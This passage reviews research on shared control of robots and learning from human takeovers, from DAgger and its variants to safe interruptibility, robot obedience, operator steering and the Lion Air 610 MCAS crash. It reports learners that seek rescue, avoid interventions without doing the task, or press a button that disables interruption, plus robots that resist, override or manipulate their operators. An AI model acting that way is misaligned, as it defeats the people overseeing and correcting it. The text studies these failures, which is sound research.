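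Wrongly inferring a preference also does more damage than wrongly copying a movement. If a person lowers a cup to pass under a shelf that the camera has missed, a robot that copies the movement will dip in the same place next time, which is harmless. A robot that infers a preference for low paths will carry every cup lower, perhaps into something else on the table. Bajcsy and colleagues left open when a robot should apply what it has learned to a new task. A gate such as OopsieRecover's limits the damage by restricting each rule to certain situations, but the software chooses those situations based on a handful of examples. Its checks can confirm only that a rule fits the recorded corrections, and several rules may fit them equally well.

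The user studies of physical corrections give little evidence of how often such misreadings would occur in daily use. In the studies by Bajcsy, Li and Bobu and their colleagues, the researchers chose the objective and showed or explained it to participants, because that was the only way to know whether the robot had learned it correctly. At home, people may push a robot before they have decided what they want, or want something different the next day.

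## Using interventions to train the machine

A robot that infers a preference from a push revises its objective and then replans. Most methods that learn from takeovers instead retrain the policy directly. The robot attempts a task, a person takes over when it goes wrong, and the recording becomes training data. If the training works, the person has less to do in the next round. In most of the systems described so far, the operator keeps steering indefinitely. With these methods, shared control is a step toward a robot that works alone, so the main test is how well the robot performs without the person.

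### Why copying an expert is not enough

The simplest way to train a policy, called behavioural cloning, is to record an expert and train a network to predict the expert's action in each state. But the recordings contain only the states the expert reached, so a small mistake puts the robot in a slightly unfamiliar state, where it is more likely to make another.

Suppose a policy makes one mistake per 1,000 steps in familiar states, and a task takes 100 steps. If mistakes didn't affect later steps, the average attempt would contain 0.1 mistakes. If the first mistake instead leaves the robot so lost that it makes a mistake at every remaining step, the average is about five, and doubling the length of the task roughly quadruples it. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the general bound. Over T steps,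 the total loss of a policy that copies an expert with error rate ε can exceed the expert's by up to T²ε.

Their remedy, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), collects the expert's advice in the states the learner reaches. The expert first demonstrates the task, and the software trains a policy on the recording. That policy then controls the robot while the expert supplies the action they would have taken in each state. The software adds these actions to all the earlier data, trains a new policy and repeats the process.

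After enough rounds, the extra cost of the best policy is at most about uTε. Here ε is the lowest error rate any available policy could achieve on the states visited in training, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert acts from then on. If an expert can recover from any mistake within a few steps, u is small and this extra cost grows only in proportion to T. But u can be as large as T when a single mistake can ruin the task, and the guarantee is then no better than for copying.

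Ross and colleagues tested this on a racing game with a track that floats in space. A policy that copied a human player kept falling off no matter how many laps it trained on, because the player's laps were all similar and showed no recoveries. After 15 rounds of DAgger, each one lap long, the kart no longer fell off. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The policy that copied it often got stuck right up against an obstacle, a position the program had never been in.

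### Letting the person choose the moment

A planning program can compute the right action in any state, but people find this hard when they aren't in control. In DAgger's basic form, the expert turns a steering wheel that has no effect. In another version, the machine receives either the expert's action or the learner's at each step, chosen by a weighted random draw. In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue that a driver perceives this switching as a delay in the controls and overcorrects, so the recorded actions are no longer good examples.

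In HG-DAgger, a human-gated version of DAgger, the learner drives until the person decides to take over, and the person then has full control until they hand it back. The software adds only the person's actions during these takeovers to the training data.

Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a two-lane road with a stationary car about every 30 m. All methods started from the same 10,000 recorded actions and collected up to 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger, which became erratic in later rounds, when the coin toss gave the person control less often. On a real car with simulated obstacles, the HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and never left the road, the DAgger policy had one collision and left the road once, and the copied policy left the road six times. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that these counts are too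 small to distinguish HG-DAgger from DAgger.

Kelly and colleagues also used the takeovers to estimate when the system was unreliable. The learner was a group of networks, and its "doubt" was how much they disagreed. The researchers recorded the doubt at each takeover and set a threshold at the average of the last quarter of these values. The trained policy's collision rate was about one-twelfth as high when it started from a state below the threshold as when it started from one above it.

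### What the timing of a takeover reveals

HG-DAgger learns from what the person does after taking over, but not from when they take over. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues use both in *Learning from Interventions* (2020). They assume that a supervisor lets the robot continue while its behavior is good enough and takes over as soon as it isn't. If so, a takeover shows that the robot was in a bad state just before, and the robot's actions were acceptable whenever the supervisor didn't intervene, even if the supervisor would have acted differently.

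Their method learns a cost Q(x, a) for each action a in state x, subject to three kinds of constraint:

Q(x, a) ≤ B for the robot's actions well before a takeover
Q(x, a) > B for its last actions before the takeover
Q(x, u) < Q(x, a) for the person's action u and every alternative a during the takeover

B is an arbitrary threshold, and the robot always picks the action with the lowest cost. Suppose a car drives itself for 60 steps and a person then steers for 10. Spencer and colleagues treated the last 15 steps before a takeover as bad, because their car planned 15 steps ahead and had probably been heading for trouble for about that long. The recording provides 45 acceptable actions, 15 bad ones and 10 to copy. HG-DAgger would use only the 10 steps steered by the person.

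A human expert used each method to train a one-tenth-scale car to take a sharp right turn. HG-DAgger needed a total of 560 steps of driving before the car consistently avoided collisions, while the other method needed 1,120. But HG-DAgger's final policy was about 60 percent jerkier and weaved from side to side. It had learned mainly from the expert's sudden recoveries, while the other method had also learned from the smooth stretches when nobody intervened.

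In simulation, Spencer and colleagues varied how strict the supervisor was. A very strict supervisor took over so early that the learner rarely made instructive mistakes, and a very lax one gave the learner almost no information. A moderately strict supervisor produced the best results.

Learning from interventions depends on the supervisor intervening consistently. According to *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026), developers can't expect that consistency from ordinary drivers. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) reports that novices stepped in significantly earlier than more experienced supervisors, often because of an obvious cue such as a robot that had stalled near a wall. The same behaviour could therefore count as bad under one supervisor and good enough under another. A supervisor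 who has looked away also doesn't intervene, and so seems to approve of everything the machine does.

The machine, rather than the operator, can choose when the operator takes over. *TimelyDAgger* (2026) monitors how unfamiliar the current situation is to a vision-language-action model (VLA) and requests a takeover when the unfamiliarity exceeds a threshold, which it adjusts after each intervention. The aim is to request help when the recording will be most useful for training, which may not be when the robot most obviously needs it.

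### Blending instead of handing over

All these methods give the person full control during an intervention. *BlenDAgger* (Smith, Sun and colleagues, 2026) instead executes the weighted average (1 − α)u + αa while the person corrects the robot, and trains the policy on the blended action. Outside interventions, the policy acts alone.

The weight depends on how well the two commands agree, how familiar the scene is to the policy, and how hard the person pushes:

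α = f(agreement) · f(confidence), with f(w) = 1/(1 + e^(−10(w − m − 0.5)))

Agreement is the cosine of the angle between the commands, and m is the strength of the push, from 0 to 1. If agreement and confidence are both 1, the policy keeps 91 percent of the control against a gentle push (m = 0.2), 25 percent against a half-strength push, and almost none against a full one. A gentle push at right angles to the policy's movement also gives the operator almost complete control, unlike under the agreement rule in *SAPS*. The software smooths the weight over time and calculates it separately for horizontal movement, vertical movement and rotation.

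Smith and colleagues compared this with HG-DAgger on two tasks with a real arm and three in simulation. Two of the researchers supplied the corrections, in five rounds of 15 attempts for each real task and 10 for each simulated one. These are the final success rates without human help:

| Task | HG-DAgger | BlenDAgger |
|---|---|---|
| Scoop almonds into a bag (real) | 15% | 50% |
| Put a can in a cupboard (real) | 40% | 70% |
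| Prepare coffee (simulated) | 19% | 27% |
| Thaw food in a microwave (simulated) | 5% | 12% |
| Pick and place (simulated) | about 90% | about 90% |

Each figure for the two real tasks comes from 20 trials, so the difference on the cupboard task alone could be due to chance. But BlenDAgger was ahead after every round on both tasks, which makes chance less likely.

Blended corrections may have this advantage because they are easier to learn. With blending, the robot's motion changed less abruptly when an intervention began or ended, and its path during interventions was closer to what the policy had already been trained on. Even a fixed weight of 0.5 beat a full handover on the coffee task, with a success rate of 15 percent after three rounds, compared with 5 percent. But the fixed weight made the robot slow to respond. Its motion took 1.15 seconds to closely match the person's command, compared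 with 0.20 seconds for the adaptive weight and 0.15 seconds for the handover.

Fourteen novices also corrected the real arm with both methods. With blending, they finished sooner and spent less time intervening, but they reported no clear difference in workload. Policies trained on their corrections improved much less than those trained on the researchers' corrections. On the almond task, the novices' full takeovers reduced the policy's success rate to zero, while their blended corrections still improved the policy. Blending may therefore protect the policy from clumsy corrections. It should help less when the policy is confidently wrong, because the blended action then includes some of the policy's error.

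### Adding a reward

A policy that only imitates corrections can't be expected to do much better than the person who made them. Reinforcement learning can exceed that person's performance because it also uses a reward for completing the task, and the corrections reduce the amount of trial and error it needs.

The newest work builds directly on HIL-SERL, which Jianlan Luo and colleagues published in 2025. A person takes over when the robot is failing, and the software stores everything, with an extra copy of the corrections. It draws half of each training batch from that extra set, which gives the corrections more weight than their share of the data. Luo and colleagues reported near-perfect success on precise manipulation tasks after one to two and a half hours of training.

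HIL-SERL trains a new policy for each task. The robotics company Physical Intelligence applied similar ideas to VLAs, which already have some skill. Its π\*0.6 model (2025) learns from demonstrations, its own attempts and people's corrections of those attempts. RL Token (2026) keeps the VLA frozen and trains a small network to refine the movements the VLA proposes.

Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *BEE*, object that RL Token replaces the VLA's proposal with the person's action in the stored data, which discards the information about what the person was correcting. BEE keeps both. From the pairs, a correction model learns to predict how a person would change a given proposal and how much such changes vary in each dimension, such as the angle of one joint. The policy then maximises the expected reward while staying close to the VLA's proposal and within the limit

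(1/D) Σ ((aᵢ − cᵢ)/σᵢ)² ≤ 0.3

Here aᵢ is the robot's movement in dimension i, cᵢ is the predicted corrected movement, σᵢ is the spread of the corrections and D is the number of dimensions. The software enforces the limit with a penalty that grows while the policy exceeds it.

Suppose people's corrections have a spread of 0.1 for one joint and 0.3 for another. If only one joint deviates from the predicted correction, it can deviate by at most about 0.08 if it is the first joint and 0.23 if it is the second. The policy must therefore roughly follow people's corrections where they agree, but it can look for something better where they don't. In the phone-charging task, the spread differed by about a factor of three between the arm's joints.

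Zhao and colleagues tested BEE on three tasks with a real two-armed robot and one in simulation. Each method had 90 attempts to learn each real task and 45 to learn the simulated one. For the methods that use corrections, about 20 of these attempts supplied them in advance. The table gives success rates over 60 trials. DSRL steers the VLA without human input by choosing the random noise from which the VLA generates its movements.

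| Task | VLA alone | DSRL | RL Token | BEE | Human control during BEE's training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug in a phone charger | 90% | 93% | 58% | 100% | 12% |
| Hang up a snack packet | 0% | 13% | 22% | 85% | 17% |
| Align a cloth | 37% | 32% | 73% | 90% | 65% |
| Place a bowl (simulated) | 28% | 30% | 77% | 90% | 27% |

On the charger and cloth tasks, the researchers trained and scored only the final, precise phase. RL Token has no public code, so they wrote their own version. It reached 97 percent on the charger task with about three times as much data as BEE, so the comparison mainly shows that BEE learns from fewer attempts.

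Imitation did harm here too, with DAgger lowering the VLA's success rate on the charger task from 90 to 63 percent. HIL-SERL had no success on the two tasks where Zhao and colleagues tried it, although the operator was in control at least 90 percent of the time. A policy that starts without a VLA has little chance of learning these long tasks from a few dozen attempts, so the failure doesn't contradict the earlier results.

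Setting a separate limit for each dimension mattered most on the hardest task. With one overall limit, the robot did equally well with the charger but far worse with the snack packet. The method assumes that consistent corrections are good ones. If an operator always approaches the socket at an awkward angle, the spread will be small and the policy will have to keep that angle. Zhao and colleagues list training with several operators as future work.

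### People step in late and often correct badly

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) examined how good corrections are. Eight people familiar with controlling robots supervised a simulated arm as it learned three tasks. The researchers had separately trained a strong policy for each task and used it to estimate how far each state was from success.

People took over after a stretch in which the robot had stopped getting closer to success. Its latest action was about as good just before a takeover as at other times. This conflicts with Spencer and colleagues' assumption that people react as soon as a state is bad, but the difference in tasks may explain why, since a car leaving the track needs immediate help, unlike a gripper that keeps missing a can. Stalled progress only partly explains the takeovers. A model based on it detected 61 percent of the moments when people were intervening,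 but only 17.5 percent of the interventions it predicted were real.

The corrections were often poor. After a typical corrective action, the shortest route to success was 3.2 times as long as after the best action, compared with 1.9 times for actions in ordinary demonstrations. The gap may be partly due to takeovers starting from awkward positions. In 30 percent of takeovers, the person left the robot further from success than before. Still, the person's action was better than the robot's in 52 to 70 percent of cases, depending on the participant. Corrections therefore contain useful information but are unreliable examples to copy.

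Q-OIL therefore treats a correction as a hint about what to try. It adds a small bonus to the reward for every step under human control, so the robot explores similar actions. It also trains the robot, weakly, to imitate the corrections. As the person intervenes less, the bonus affects less of the data and the robot learns more from the task reward.

A simple bonus would backfire. Reinforcement learning values an action partly by what follows it, so the value of a takeover spreads to the mistakes that caused it. With a bonus of 0.5 and a discount of 1 percent per step, an action ten steps before the takeover would gain about 0.45. The robot would learn that getting stuck pays. Q-OIL prevents this with two value estimates:

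task value = task reward + γ · (task value of the next state)
optimistic value = task reward + bonus + γ · (task value of the next state)

where γ is the discount factor, 0.99 in the example. The policy follows the optimistic value, but the bonus never enters the value of a later state, so it can't spread backwards. In simulation, success fell as the bonus grew when the researchers used a single estimate, and stayed stable over a fiftyfold range of bonuses when they used two.

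When one person supervised a real arm on three tasks (putting a pen in a bowl, unbuttoning a shirt and inserting a peg), Q-OIL's success rates were 10 to 50 percent higher than the other methods', with almost 30 percent less human effort. Teegavarapu and colleagues also used Q-OIL to improve a VLA on two-armed tasks. The robot put a bottle in a backpack's side pocket in half of 30 trials, while a version without the bonus never succeeded. It poured coffee beans from a test tube in seven of ten trials, compared with three without the bonus, but that difference could be due to chance.

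In simulation, HG-DAgger, which imitates the operator's corrections, was competitive with Q-OIL when the corrections came from a perfect expert, but Q-OIL's lead grew as the corrections got worse. Simple imitation may therefore be adequate for a company with skilled operators, but less adequate for a robot that learns from its owner.

### Learners that rely on rescue or avoid interruption

A learner may treat the person's interventions as part of the task, and the leaking bonus is one case of this problem. *HAIM-DRL* (2024) describes a simulated self-driving car that learned from an expert's takeovers. Without the part of the method that discourages interventions, the car tended to drive straight at the edge of the road. The expert always took over there, which inflated the values the car was learning from.

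RLIF, a 2024 method by Jianlan Luo and colleagues, trains a robot with a penalty for interventions as its only reward. But a robot can avoid interventions without doing its job. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) gives the example of a simulated lunar lander whose supervisor intervenes only when it descends too fast near the ground. Under RLIF, the lander learned to avoid interventions by staying away from the ground.

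They show mathematically that this is a general problem. Only the best policy avoids all interventions if the supervisor intervenes at every departure from the best action, but a great many policies avoid them if the supervisor objects to just one bad action in one state. Most of those policies may be useless, and nothing in RLIF then favors a useful one.

Their method, RIFT, adds a second penalty for departing from the policy the robot started with. The robot then chooses a way to avoid interventions that is close to what it was already doing. With this penalty, the lander learned to land. RIFT helps only if the original policy contains some information about the task. When the researchers started from a policy that had learned only to avoid interventions, RIFT barely improved it. All the supervisors in their experiments were programs.

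In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong had instead aimed to make the learner indifferent to interruption. In their example, a robot can sort boxes in a warehouse or get more reward by fetching boxes from outside, but when it rains a person has to stop it and bring it in. Suppose the reward is 10 for fetching and 6 for sorting, and it rains half the time. If the robot's learning takes the interruptions into account, fetching averages 5 and the robot learns to stay inside. Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if it eventually learns the policy that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it, which here is fetching.

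Whether it does so depends on how it estimates the value of an action. Two standard rules move the estimate towards these targets, where r is the reward, x′ is the next state and a higher Q is better:

Q-learning: r + γ · max Q(x′, a′)
Sarsa: r + γ · Q(x′, a′), where a′ is the action the robot actually takes next

Orseau and Armstrong model an interruption as a temporary replacement of the robot's own actions. The replacement doesn't change Q-learning's target, which uses the best next action whether or not the robot takes it, so going outside keeps its value of 10 (ignoring the discount). Sarsa's target includes the forced return, so the value falls to 5. They prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not, but Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if a′ is the action the robot would have chosen without the interruption. The same reasoning applies to rescue, since what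 a person does after a mistake doesn't raise the value Q-learning assigns to it.

The proof assumes a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and a learner that never stops trying every action in every state. Interruptions may become almost certain over time, but this must happen slowly enough for the learner to keep finding out what happens without them. The reward must also not depend on the interruption, which rules out RLIF's penalty and Q-OIL's bonus. The result concerns what the robot eventually learns, so it doesn't guarantee good behaviour while the robot is learning. It also doesn't cover the neural networks that modern robots use.

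Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind tested two such networks in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017). The shortest route to a goal crossed a square where the agent had a 50 percent chance of being stopped, and a detour led to a button that disabled the interruption. Both agents learned to press the button. The theorem about Q-learning does not apply to one of them, Rainbow, even though Rainbow is a descendant of Q-learning. To learn faster, Rainbow adds up the rewards over several actual steps before applying the maximum, and those steps include the interruption.

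## Who should prevail when operator and machine disagree

Research on safe interruption assumes that a person should be able to stop a robot, but leaves open whether the robot should follow every other order. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) begins with two contrasting cases. A self-driving car should hand over control if its owner takes over because the car is going too fast in the snow, but it shouldn't let a child switch on manual driving by accident.

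They compare a robot that always carries out the operator's order with one that uses the orders to infer what the operator wants and then does whatever serves that best. As in the work on physical corrections, the reward is a weighted sum of features with weights that only the operator knows, and the operator sometimes makes mistakes. If u is the order and a is the action the robot takes, the robot's "autonomy advantage" is

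Δ = E[R(a) − R(u)]

which is the average extra reward it earns compared with obeying. A robot that always obeys has Δ = 0, so it can never do better than its operator.

Milli and colleagues prove that, if its model is right, a robot that best infers what the operator wants and acts on it does at least as well on average as an obedient robot. They also prove that it always obeys only if the operator never makes mistakes. When the operator makes more mistakes, the robot's eventual advantage is larger but takes longer to reach, because mistaken orders are weaker evidence of what the operator wants.

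### Two cups and a missing feature

Suppose an assistive arm fetches either a small or a large cup at each meal. The operator always wants the small one but selects the large one by mistake 20 percent of the time. An arm that always obeys brings the right cup at 80 percent of meals. An arm that follows the majority of the orders so far brings the right cup about 90 percent of the time by the third meal, and almost always in the long run. If the right cup is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, the second arm eventually gains about 0.2 per meal over the first by disobeying about one order in five.

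Now suppose the operator wants the small cup for coffee, at 70 percent of meals, and the large cup for water, at the other 30 percent. The software has no feature for the drink. With the same rate of mistakes, 62 percent of the orders are for the small cup. The software treats the orders for the large cup as mistakes and eventually brings the small cup every time, which is right at only 70 percent of meals. The advantage is now −0.1, so the operator would be better off with an obedient arm.

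In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots whose models lacked relevant features disobeyed too often and sometimes did worse than obedient robots. Robots whose models had irrelevant extra features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than obedient robots. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should include too many features rather than too few.

They also propose a check for missing features. The robot obeys for a trial period, which lasted ten orders in the simulations. For each order, the software calculates what the robot would have done if that order had been its only evidence. The calculated action should nearly always match the order, because some set of weights usually makes the ordered action the best one. If the two often differ, the model probably lacks a feature, and the robot keeps obeying. In the simulations, the check improved the results of robots with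 missing features and did not hurt the others.

The check relies on orders that make no sense under the robot's model, so it would miss the problem with the two cups. An order for either cup makes sense by itself, as a preference for small or large cups. The check could work if there were also a medium cup that the operator liked for its handle, since no weight on size alone makes the medium cup best.

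This analysis is theoretical, and the simulated preferences were random numbers. It also considers only the result, so an operator who gets the right cup because the arm overrides an order is rated the same as one who asked for that cup. If people dislike being overruled, each override has a drawback. In the first example, overriding is worthwhile only if the operator minds it less than getting the wrong cup.

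### What users have preferred

In the two conflicting studies that Dragan and Srinivasa tried to reconcile, each participant used only one type of control, so none of them chose between manual control and autonomy.

In *On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction* (2010), Kim, Hazlett and colleagues had ten people with spinal cord injuries use a robot arm to fetch objects from two shelves, in one session a week for three weeks. One group controlled the hand's position and rotation directly. The other clicked on an object in a camera image, and the arm fetched it automatically. The automatic group needed less time and fewer commands overall. However, *How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction* (Kim, Knudsen and colleagues, 2012) reports that the manual group improved with practice and that the two groups' completion times were comparable by the end of the study.

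Participants rated the device's effect on their lives from −3 to 3, with an average of 2.19 in the manual group and 2.00 in the automatic group. With ten people, that difference could easily be due to chance, so the study shows only that autonomy did not clearly increase satisfaction. The correlation between clicks and satisfaction is more informative. It was −0.90 in the automatic group, where people who needed more clicks were much less satisfied, but only −0.30 in the manual group. Kim and colleagues conclude that users tolerate their own poor performance better than the machine's. In interviews, participants said they could benefit from the autonomy, but those with manual control liked being in charge.

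*Assisted Teleoperation Strategies for Aggressively Controlling a Robot Arm with 2D Input* (You and Hauser, 2011) divided 22 novices among five ways of controlling a simulated arm with a mouse in cluttered scenes. The group whose software planned the arm's path finished twice as fast as any other and rated their overall satisfaction highly. But people whose software avoided obstacles for them, including this group, felt noticeably less in control than those without that help.

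Task difficulty explains part of the conflict, as Dragan and Srinivasa argued, because autonomy saved much more time in You and Hauser's cluttered scenes. Machine error explains another part, because bad help slows operators down and reduces their control. But the two studies also differed in their participants, robots and questionnaires, and the groups were too small to show how much each difference mattered.

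In *Is More Autonomy Always Better?*, Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues (2020) had a robot feed pieces of fruit to ten people with mobility impairments. In the low-autonomy mode, the user chose how the fork should pick up the food, when it should approach and at what angle it should reach the mouth. In each of the other modes, the robot made one of these decisions itself, and the researchers deliberately made it choose wrongly some of the time. Participants had no significant preference between the modes, and automating a single decision did not noticeably reduce their effort.

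On average, they said they would accept the feeding robot failing to pick up the food about 30 percent of the time and making an error in bringing it to the mouth about 25 percent of the time. Both figures are higher than the 16 percent at which aggressive help stopped saving time in Dragan and Srinivasa's study, probably because the feeding robot corrected its own errors after one try, whereas a wrong prediction in the earlier study was hard to undo.

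The robot makes the movements in all the modes, so the study compares ways of dividing decisions. One participant owned an arm without autonomy and said that eating one piece of fruit with it would take about 45 minutes, whereas a trial in the study took a minute and a half. Another wanted to give one command and have the robot decide everything except the speed. A third preferred autonomy until something went wrong, and then wanted the robot to ask how to proceed.

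### Letting users set the amount of help

Users differ, so they could choose for themselves how much the robot helps. Gopinath, Jain and Argall (2016), in *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics*, tested this with 17 people, four of whom had spinal cord injuries. The robot blended its commands with the user's, and its share of control rose with its confidence in its prediction of the user's goal. After trying several fixed settings, participants asked for "more" or "less" help. A researcher then changed the confidence levels at which help began and reached its maximum, and the maximum amount of help.

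Each participant chose a setting for each of two tasks, which gave 34 settings. In seven cases people were slower with their own setting than with the maximum help, and in 14 they had to change joystick modes more often. They had tried the maximum and still chose less, so some were evidently willing to give up speed or convenience for control. In most cases, though, their choice did not make them clearly slower.

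Between the first and second tasks, participants with injuries increased the help on average, while uninjured participants reduced it even though their performance got worse. Only four participants were injured, so this is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to set the level of help from tests on able-bodied volunteers. The researchers also describe the two groups' performance with customised help as statistically equivalent because the difference in completion time was no longer significant (p = 0.096), but a non-significant difference between such small groups doesn't show that they performed equally well.

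Alternatively, the machine could adjust its help automatically. In a study of 20 people, eight with spinal cord injuries, *Characterization of Assistive Robot Arm Teleoperation* (2020) identified measures that software can calculate during a task and that correlate with how difficult the user finds it. Some of these measures differed between injured and uninjured people, so a designer would have to calibrate them for the intended users.

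Some disagreements arise only because the machine has inferred the wrong goal. Walker, Yang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Fast Explicit-Input Assistance for Teleoperation in Clutter* that these errors can make operators steer unnaturally just to signal what they want. Their interface lets the operator state the goal directly, so the machine doesn't have to infer it, but the machine may still have evidence that the goal is a bad one.

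### Steering the operator

Hindsight optimisation and most of its relatives assume that the operator has chosen the correct goal. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017) drops this assumption. In its example, an operator steers an arm towards the left of two bottles, but the robot has information that the right one is better, perhaps because the left one is too heavy. The robot tries to change the operator's mind and gives way if that fails.

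The software estimates both the operator's goal and the operator's "adaptability", the probability of switching to whichever goal the robot appears to be heading for. The robot starts by moving straight ahead, which keeps both bottles within reach, and records the operator's response. Suppose adaptability can be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent, all equally likely at first, so the average is 50 percent. If the robot clearly heads right and the operator clearly insists on the left, the average falls to 25 percent, and after a second refusal it falls to about 17 percent.

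The robot earns 11 points for the better bottle and 10 for the other, and loses 0.32 for each step on which it visibly pursues a different goal from the operator's. Three steps of disagreement lose it 0.96 points, slightly less than the extra point it gets for the better bottle, and four steps lose it more than that point. The robot therefore benefits from resisting only if the operator is likely to give in soon. Without this penalty, it would ignore the operator completely, because the joystick only sends it a signal and doesn't move the arm.

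In the experiment, 51 people first chose which of two bottles to clear from a table, and the researchers then defined the other as better. Of the 17 people whose robot helped with their own goal, 15 kept to their bottle in all three trials. Of the 16 with the adaptive robot, 12 switched at least once and nine did so in the last trial. The other 18 had a robot that always went to the "better" bottle, and they trusted it significantly less than the adaptive group trusted theirs. People did not trust the adaptive robot significantly less than the one that helped with their own goal.

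The researchers report this as better team performance with little loss of trust. But the bottle was better only because they defined it that way, so the performance score measures how often people went along with the robot's programmed goal. The trust comparison is also flawed, because the researchers warned participants with the two adaptable robots that the robot had "a mind of its own" but describe no such warning for the robot that ignored people. Some of the distrust of that robot may have come from surprise.

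The obvious objection is that this is manipulation. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025) defines a robot as influencing people when it increases its own reward by "manipulating the human's behavior". The definition doesn't require the person to benefit. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017), a summary of research by Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues, describes a robot that may even fail on purpose to teach its partner something.

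A planner can also end up manipulating people without anyone intending it. *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (2021) models a person who, when distrustful, does the opposite of what the robot recommends. The robot can then get the action it is planning for by recommending the opposite, and may even act to keep trust low. Adding a reward for gaining trust mostly corrected this, but not in the last interaction, because the robot then had no future trust to lose. The manipulation disappeared under a model in which distrustful people ignore the robot and decide for themselves.

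*Responsible Personalisation* (2026) describes manipulation as influence that ignores or opposes the person's interests, and considers the risk greatest in long-term use, where the influence can accumulate. By that standard, guiding someone away from a bottle that is too heavy may be acceptable. Nikolaidis's robot also gives way to anyone who insists, but people who yield easily then get their own choice least often. Some may yield because they are tired or find the joystick hard to use. The robot could avoid much of the problem by explaining that the left bottle is too heavy. The operator could then judge the reason, which is impossible when the robot only resists. Nikolaidis and colleagues were already working on adding speech to the method.

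### Lion Air flight 610

The adaptive robot stops resisting when the operator insists, but the automatic trim system on the Boeing 737 MAX kept resisting. On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after taking off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee published its final report a year later.

The system, called MCAS, pushed the nose down by adjusting the trim, the tail setting that holds the nose at a steady angle. Boeing designed it to make the MAX handle like earlier 737s when the nose was too high, according to AirlineRatings. The investigators found that it relied on a single sensor to measure the angle at which the wing meets the air, and that this sensor gave false readings, according to the Associated Press's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* (2019). Flight data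 showed the pilots struggling while the system kept pushing the nose down, according to DW's *Crashed Lion Air plane not airworthy* (2018). The pilots could raise the nose again with trim switches on the control column, but MCAS could restart a few seconds after they released them.

MCAS did not reduce its authority, no matter how often the pilots opposed it. But software that always yielded to a persistent pilot would also be dangerous, because a pilot who wrongly pulls up in a real stall opposes it in the same way. Telling a false alarm from a real stall requires independent evidence, and MCAS relied on only one sensor. Each time it pushed the nose down, it used the same false reading, so the repetition added no evidence that the nose was too high.

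An override is also of little use to an operator who doesn't know what the machine is doing or how to turn it off. The investigators found that nobody had told the pilots how to respond quickly if the system malfunctioned. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem at once and that overriding the system would "not require exceptional piloting skill or strength", according to *Lion Air Flight 610*, an anonymous online summary that quotes the final report. Near the end of the flight, the first officer was pulling on the control column with a force of 103 pounds (about 47 kg). Two cockpit switches would have cut the power to the trim motor, and the crew of the aircraft's previous flight had used them.

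MCAS was not the only cause of the crash. The final report lists nine contributing factors, including maintenance and training (Molloy, 2019, *Lion Air Flight 610*). The case also differs from a dispute with an assistive arm, because an arm can usually stop and wait for instructions but an aircraft can't. In addition, MCAS did not try to infer what the pilots wanted, so it was closer to a safety filter than to a goal-predicting assistant.

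MCAS's reliance on one sensor is relevant to shared autonomy. The robot arm in Javdani's feeding study that kept pulling the fork away from the food made the same kind of error, though the worst likely result was a missed bite. Boeing's redesigned MCAS compares two sensors, limits repeated activation and keeps its authority low enough for pilots to overcome with the control column.

### What would settle the dispute

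Milli's argument depends on how often an overruled operator would later agree that the machine was right. None of the preference studies measured this. In most of them the researchers chose the task, and Nikolaidis and colleagues also decided which bottle was better. In a useful study, people with disabilities would pursue their own goals, and researchers would record every disagreement with the machine and ask the operators afterwards which action they would have wanted.

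This takes time, because distinguishing a machine that is right in 60 percent of disagreements from one that is right in half requires about 200 disagreements for the usual 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. At three a day, one user would need more than two months. Kim's participants had three weekly sessions. For *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System*, Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues had one man with quadriplegia, a co-author of the study, use a feeding robot at home for five days and ten meals. Users could pause or redirect the robot at any time, and the researchers concluded that this control helped users overcome many unexpected problems.

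Such studies should also report the operator's sense of control and task performance separately, because a single satisfaction score can hide a gain in one and a loss in the other. *Affective Shared Autonomy* (Liang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reported both for 30 people who operated a pair of robot arms. The software offered help when it detected continued stress, frustration, fatigue or sadness from the operator's face, heart signals and movements. Compared with manual control, it increased operators' focused or happy states by up to 39.7 percent, while task performance and the sense of control stayed about the same.

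Separate measurements would be most informative if users could also adjust the help over several months, as Gopinath's participants did within a single session. If they still chose a slower setting after learning how reliable the machine was, that would be good evidence that they valued control for its own sake. If they gradually asked for more help, their earlier choices would look more like caution about an unfamiliar machine.

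## Can a supervising person still take over?

Letting the operator override the machine helps only if the operator notices the problem in time. In many cars now on sale, software steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver watches the road, which engineers call Level 2 automation. At Level 3, the driver may read or play a game but must take over when the car signals. Both are close to traded control, because the machine drives until the person steps in.

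A Level 2 driver is always responsible for driving safely. That seems fair if being able to intervene at any moment gives the driver control of the car, but many philosophers and psychologists doubt that it does.

### Tracking and tracing

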